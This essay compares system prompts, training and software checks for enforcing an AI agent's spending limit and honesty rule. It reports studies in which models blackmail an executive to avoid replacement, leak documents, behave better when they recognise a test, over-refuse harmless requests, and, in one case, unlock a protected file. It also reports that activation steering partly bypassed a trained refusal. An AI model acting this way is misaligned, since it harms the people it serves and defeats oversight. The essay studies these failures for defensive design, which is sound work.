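Suppose a company's email agent orders supplies and answers customers' questions, and the company adds two rules. The agent may spend at most $100 a day without a manager's approval, and it must not deceive customers. The company can write both rules in the system prompt. The model's developer could also train the model to follow them, or software outside the model could block actions that break them.

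### What a safety instruction changes

A prompt that tells a model to be careful usually makes it refuse more harmful requests. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method widely used in psychology, separates these two effects. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discriminability is

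d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and response bias is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and a safety prompt raises these rates to 93% and 26%. The model separates the two kinds of request no better than before, since d′ is 2.12 both without the prompt (0.84 + 1.28) and with it (1.48 + 0.64). The prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse requests of either kind, which lowers c from 0.22 to −0.42. A test that included only harmful requests would show this as a clear improvement.

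If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, the prompt prevents 1.3 harmful answers on average and causes about 158 unnecessary refusals. At that rate, the prompt is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than about 120 unnecessary refusals.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found much the same pattern in 13 models. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority came in a vague version, an explicit version with conditions, and an explicit version that also covered doubtful cases. The table shows the average results for each level of detail. The last two columns give the refusal rates a model would have with exactly these values of d′ and c.

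| System prompt | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with fallback | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

Models refused more readily when prompts were more detailed, although some of the most detailed prompts warned against refusing harmless requests. The level of detail made too little difference to d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, to rule out chance. Whether the prompt emphasised refusing or answering had a detectable effect on d′, but a larger one on c, which measures a model's overall tendency to refuse. It accounted for about 8% of the variation in d′ that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 29% for c. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing.

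Differences between models were far larger. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek made its model by training Llama 3.3 70B further on reasoning. The original Llama scored 2.29, so training can greatly reduce discriminability.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's evidence is much stronger for the ten open models, which received 850 requests each, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received 28 to 30 each. Their main analysis compares prompts with one another and leaves out the condition with no system prompt. Their d′ counts only refusals, so if a prompt leads a model to answer a dangerous request with safe advice, that reply counts as a failure to refuse. A small language model labelled the replies, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with its label 69% of the time.

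*PsychoSafe* (2026) does test a model with no system prompt. Adding a safety prompt to Qwen3.5-27B raised its refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, and of safe requests that looked dangerous from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, d′ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell from 0.44 to −0.04. A version of the model trained on examples of good refusals refused only 3.6% to 9.2% of the safe requests, depending on the prompt. But the safety prompt increased refusals of unsafe requests more than training did, so the trained model's low rate of unnecessary refusals doesn't by itself show that training made it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

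### Prohibitions under pressure

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for, so refusing harmful requests is only part of safety. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes simulations in which a model works as a company's email agent. In one, it learns from the company's email that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In another, it can send confidential documents to a rival company. The system prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicts with the company's new direction.

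Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and leaked documents in 96%. Anthropic then added three rules to the system prompt, which forbade the model to endanger human safety, use people's private affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information outside the company. Blackmail fell to 37% and leaking to 75%. The rule against disclosure, which had the smaller effect, closely resembles the email agent's rule about outsiders.

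The goal in the prompt also affected how often the model leaked information. When Anthropic removed the threat of replacement and tried eight goals, the rate ranged from 2% for a goal of putting ethical principles first to 84% for one about individual autonomy. An operator may therefore gain more by rewriting an emphatic goal than by adding a prohibition. The scenarios were contrived and left the model few other ways to pursue its goal, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary work.

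*From 8B to Frontier*, a later study posted on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 22 models and compared blackmail with and without added safety instructions.

| Model | No safety instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
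| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The same kind of safety instruction nearly eliminated blackmail in some models and had no effect on it in another. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, safety instructions reduced leaking from 54% to 12%, a much larger proportional drop than for blackmail. When the prompt instead told V4 Pro that all strategies were acceptable, it leaked in every run.

Five recent Claude and GPT models blackmailed in at most 1% of runs in every condition tested, even when the prompt permitted any strategy. An instruction can't lower a rate that is already zero, so something other than the safety prompt prevents blackmail in these models. It may be training, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, and a commenter on the post suggested that this explains the low rates. Such recognition can make a large difference. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider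 whether the scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested.

### The argument for training

These results suggest an argument for putting safety rules into the model itself:

1. Safety rules must hold in every context in which the model acts.
2. Rules given only in the context do not hold in every context.
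3. Norms that a model learns in training hold better.
4. Developers can train in the rules that safety requires.

If all four statements are true, developers should train safety rules into models instead of leaving them to operators' prompts. How true each statement is depends on the rule.

It makes sense to require that a rule against deception hold everywhere, because a customer-service agent should hardly ever mislead a customer in a way that harms them. The spending limit is different because it applies to one company and a manager can lift it. How reliably an agent must follow a rule also depends on how often the rule applies and how much harm a violation does. An agent that makes 10,000 purchasing decisions a year and stays within the limit 99.9% of the time will break it about ten times. That may be tolerable if each mistake costs $20, but not if one mistake can empty an account.

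The case against rules in the context has also weakened. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 98% of the time. Chen found no rise in violations after compaction when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, and pinning protects other rules in the same way. Reminders can restore some of the influence a rule loses during a long conversation.

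Even with these gains, a rule in the context isn't fully dependable. Preserving the text guarantees only that the model receives it, and at 98% the user still prevails in one conflict in 50. Developers also achieved much of the improvement by training models to respect system prompts. Since a rule in the prompt relies on that trained tendency to obey, the choice is partly between training only the general tendency and training the specific rule too.

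### How developers train a rule in

One method, context distillation, trains the effect of a prompt into the model's weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the same model serves as teacher, with the prompt in its context, and as student, without it. Training adjusts the student until it responds as the teacher would, so the prompt is no longer needed.

In the version described in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student first writes a complete response without the prompt. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Dongre and colleagues used for drift, between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at each token. Because the student writes the responses, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Suppose the email agent must choose between an inside and an outside address. The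 student picks the outside one with probability 45%, and the teacher, which has the rule, with probability 5%. The divergence is about 0.69, and it falls to zero when the student's probability is also 5%. The student therefore learns the teacher's remaining violations as well as its compliance, unless someone removes the bad examples or adds another training signal.

In most of the settings examined in *When Context Returns* (2026), putting the original context back in a distilled model's prompt lowered its accuracy, sometimes causing it to miss questions it had answered correctly without the context. A company that trains a rule into a model and also leaves it in the prompt as a precaution should test that combination, because it may work worse than either alone. The paper proposes training the model to respond the same way whether or not the context is there.

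In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied a similar method to harmful acts by agents. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses to scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means but declined to do so. To generate some sets of responses, they added instructions to the system prompt, telling the model, for example, to be open about its reasoning and leave final decisions to people. They deleted those instructions before training. The table shows the average rate of harmful acts across three tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

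| Training data | Amount of text | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Responses that decline the unethical option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, written with extra instructions | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

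Every example in the first training set showed the right action, but training on them reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. The extra instructions led the model to explain its values as well as decline, and training on those explanations worked much better. The advice in the last row came from ordinary chats in which the user rather than the model faced the dilemma. It was the least similar to the tests, but it required far less text and gave the best overall result in a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios similar to the tests had done little beyond those tests.

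Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on written principles. They generated documents about Claude's constitution, in the style of ordinary pretraining text, and stories about AI systems that behave well. They trained the model on these before giving it a small amount of chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer chats. The models that had learned it better also tended to blackmail less, though a model could memorise such documents without acting on them.

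The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that principles would withstand training that rewards cheating.

### Whether trained-in norms hold

Two results support the claim that training makes norms more durable. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations of company rules far more than violations of trained-in norms. In the blackmail tests, the newest models did not act on permission to misbehave. However, other evidence shows that a trained-in norm can also depend on the context.

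How well safety training works depends partly on the situations it covers. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it carried over poorly to agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped somewhat, even though the model never needed the tools.

In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much better when the agent in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names weakened the link to the character that safety training had shaped. A developer's tests of "Claude" may therefore overstate how well the model behaves when a company gives it another name, such as "Alex".

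Long or complicated contexts can also weaken refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 models still refused 95% of openly harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, but only 40% to 45% when they had to infer the harmful purpose. Even in short contexts, the models refused only 52% to 60% of such requests, so most of the gap comes from having to infer the purpose and a smaller part from length.

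*DIAL* (2026) tests more directly whether adherence built in by training lasts through a conversation. DIAL is a small trained network attached to a language model whose own numbers stay fixed. It takes an instruction, such as to write like Shakespeare, separately from the conversation and adjusts the model's activations at every token. Its training target combines p₀, the probability of a token without the instruction, and p₁, its probability with the instruction in the prompt:

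p₀^(1−α) × p₁^α,

scaled so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. The number α sets how strongly the instruction applies. If the choice of an outside address has a probability of 45% without a rule and 5% with it, the target is 17% at α = 0.5, 5% at α = 1 and 0.3% at α = 2.

The researchers tried this on Gemma-2-9B in ten-turn conversations, each with a concept for the responses to express. They compared DIAL at α = 2 with an ordinary prompt in the first message. They also used the same training signal to adjust a small set of weights inside the model, a technique called LoRA. That version read the concept from a line at the start of its first response. Two other models rated each response from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

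| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

At turn 10, the prompt and LoRA had lost nearly all their effect, scoring close to the 0.16 of a model with no instruction. DIAL's effect lasted longer but also faded, even though it reapplied the instruction at every token. It had been trained only on single responses. Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests removed most of the decline. On a score that also covers fluency and relevance, the retrained DIAL stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10.

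The same long-context training didn't fix the problem for LoRA, which still depended on a line of text at the start of the conversation. It had learned to use that line, but not to keep using it later in the conversation. LoRA's result is therefore weak evidence about norms that operate without any text in the context. Repeating the concept in every message also helped, raising the ordinary prompt's score at turn 10 from 0.20 to 1.27.

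The experiment tested style in a fairly small model, and its Shakespeare scores do not measure safety. But it shows that training on short exchanges can produce adherence that fades in longer ones. *DIAL* warns that adherence is "learned rather than guaranteed" and reports that steering could partly bypass a trained-in refusal. Phi-4-14B refused to adopt an evil persona when prompted, but partly expressed it when DIAL supplied the same instruction through the activations.

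Training can also make a model refuse too much. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models learn to treat harmless wording in safety examples as a cue to refuse, then reject innocent requests that contain it. A developer who measures only refusals of harmful requests can mistake a greater general tendency to refuse for a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator testing a new safety prompt can make the same mistake.

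A model can also pass a familiar test but misbehave elsewhere. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In Anthropic's simulations, models acted against a user's instructions even after substantial progress on the original blackmail test. Training makes some norms more durable, but they still need testing in the situations where the model will work.

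### Rules that change too often to train

Developers cannot train every necessary rule into a model, because many rules are local. One model serves thousands of companies with different spending limits, approved suppliers and staff lists. Even a model trained for one company's $100 limit would apply the wrong limit once a manager raised it to $150.

Separate training for each company would solve only part of the problem. *Doc-to-LoRA* describes a way to convert a document into a small set of additional weights almost immediately, without a slow training run. But someone would still have to replace those weights whenever the limit changed and check that the old figure no longer influenced the model. A manager also couldn't read the current limit from the weights.

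Some facts also exist only while the agent is working. Whether a $30 order is allowed depends on how much the agent has already spent that day, and earlier training can't supply that total. A developer can train the general habit of finding the operator's limit and respecting it, but the figure itself has to come from outside training.

A trained habit and a rule in the prompt can support each other. In the experiments by Camassa and Shiller, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to an instruction far more often when the instruction agreed with its trained values, so a prompt against a particular misleading sales tactic may work better in a model that has already learned not to deceive. The specific figure in a $100 spending limit gets no such help, because choosing $100 over another amount is not a question of honesty.

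### Permissions in software

Because an agent can spend money only by sending a request to a tool, the company can put a software check between the agent and the tool. When the agent requests an order, the check reads the price and adds it to the amount already spent that day. If the total is $100 or less, the order goes through. Otherwise the check rejects the order and returns a message that a manager must approve it.

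This limit holds whatever the model attends to, so the order won't go through even if the model has lost the rule in a summary, copied a bad example or concluded that the company would want an exception. Chen points out that many systems for enforcing policies on agents assume that the policy is present when the agent decides. That is a weakness if the check is another language model that reads the policy from the conversation, but not if a program keeps the limit in its own settings, which compaction doesn't affect.

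A rule suits this kind of enforcement if a program can recognise a violation from the request alone, because the program can then block the request before anything happens. The rule in Chen's spending test qualifies, since a program graded the test by comparing the price with $100. Such a check refuses every forbidden order and no permitted one, so H is 100%, F is zero, and d′ is infinite.

That perfect score applies only to orders that pass through the check. An agent that can also use a web browser might buy something with a card saved on a shop's website. It might start a free trial that becomes a paid subscription next month, or order in another currency. The company has to close or check each of these routes. It must also ensure that the agent can't change the checks. The coding agent that unlocked a protected file to finish its edit could do so because it had permission to change the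 lock.

A check also enforces only the rule someone wrote. If the rule limits each order to $100 but doesn't limit the total, an agent can place five orders of $90. If it covers orders but not refunds, the agent can still give money away. Such mistakes are easier to correct than a lapse by the model because they happen the same way every time.

Some actions are too varied for a fixed rule but rare enough for a person to review. Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for any action with irreversible consequences and limiting the information an agent can see. An agent that never receives a confidential document can't leak it, even if nobody has written a rule about it. However, limiting information also limits what the agent can do, and waiting for approval slows it down.

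Another model can check what a program can't, such as whether a message is misleading. Self-checking caught most formatting violations in Kariyappa and Suh's tests but was much less effective against a persistent attacker. A model used as a check has its own d′ and c, so it will miss some violations and block some acceptable messages. It therefore doesn't offer the guarantee that a program comparing two numbers does.

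### Two rules compared

The table compares the three options for the spending limit and the rule against deceiving customers. "Coverage" means the range of situations in which an option can act at all.

| Rule and property | Prompt | Training | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit: reliability | Often good, never certain | Poor, because the limit varies | Exact at every checked route |
| Spending limit: speed of change | Immediate | Slow, or new weights for each change | Immediate |
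| Spending limit: inspection | Easy to read, hard to predict | Only through tests | Easy to read and to test |
| Spending limit: coverage | Any purchase the model recognises as one | General respect for limits | Only the routes with a check |
| Deception: reliability | Depends heavily on the model | Better when training is broad | Exact only for specified facts |
| Deception: speed of change | Immediate | Slow, but the rule seldom changes | Immediate for those facts |
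| Deception: inspection | Easy to read, hard to predict | Only through tests | Easy to read and to test |
| Deception: coverage | Any message, if the model sees the problem | Any message, if training carries over | A few kinds of statement |

A purchasing agent's spending limit belongs mainly in software, but it's still useful to state it in the prompt. An agent that knows the limit can choose a cheaper supplier or ask a manager first, instead of having its order rejected. If it ignores the prompt and exceeds the limit, the software still rejects the order, so the company loses some time but no money.

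Deception is much harder to check for with software. Suppose a customer asks whether a subscription is easy to cancel, and the contract includes a $40 cancellation fee. The agent answers that cancelling takes two clicks. This is true, and a program that compares prices with the contract would find nothing wrong with it. The reply is misleading because it omits the fee, and recognising that requires understanding what the customer wants to know.

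Training has the advantage here because a model has to apply that understanding in every reply, including those that no operator foresaw. Training on reasons also suits this rule better than a list of forbidden sentences, since no list could cover every way to mislead someone. The prompt can then supply local facts, for example that customers who ask about cancelling must be told about the fee. Software can add a notice of the fee to every reply that mentions cancellation, which makes this deception harder even if the model tries it.

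Rules trained into a model are still hard to inspect. A regulator can read a prompt or a spending check, but must infer a trained-in rule from the model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Being able to read a prompt doesn't fully solve this, because the same instruction can affect models differently. One safety instruction cut a DeepSeek model's blackmail rate from 95% to 10% but left another's unchanged.

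The two rules can also apply to the same task. If the software rejects a $110 order, the agent may still tell the employee that the supplies are on their way. The check has protected the money, but the misinformed employee will stop looking for another supplier. To prevent that, the software can send its own record of the order with the agent's message.
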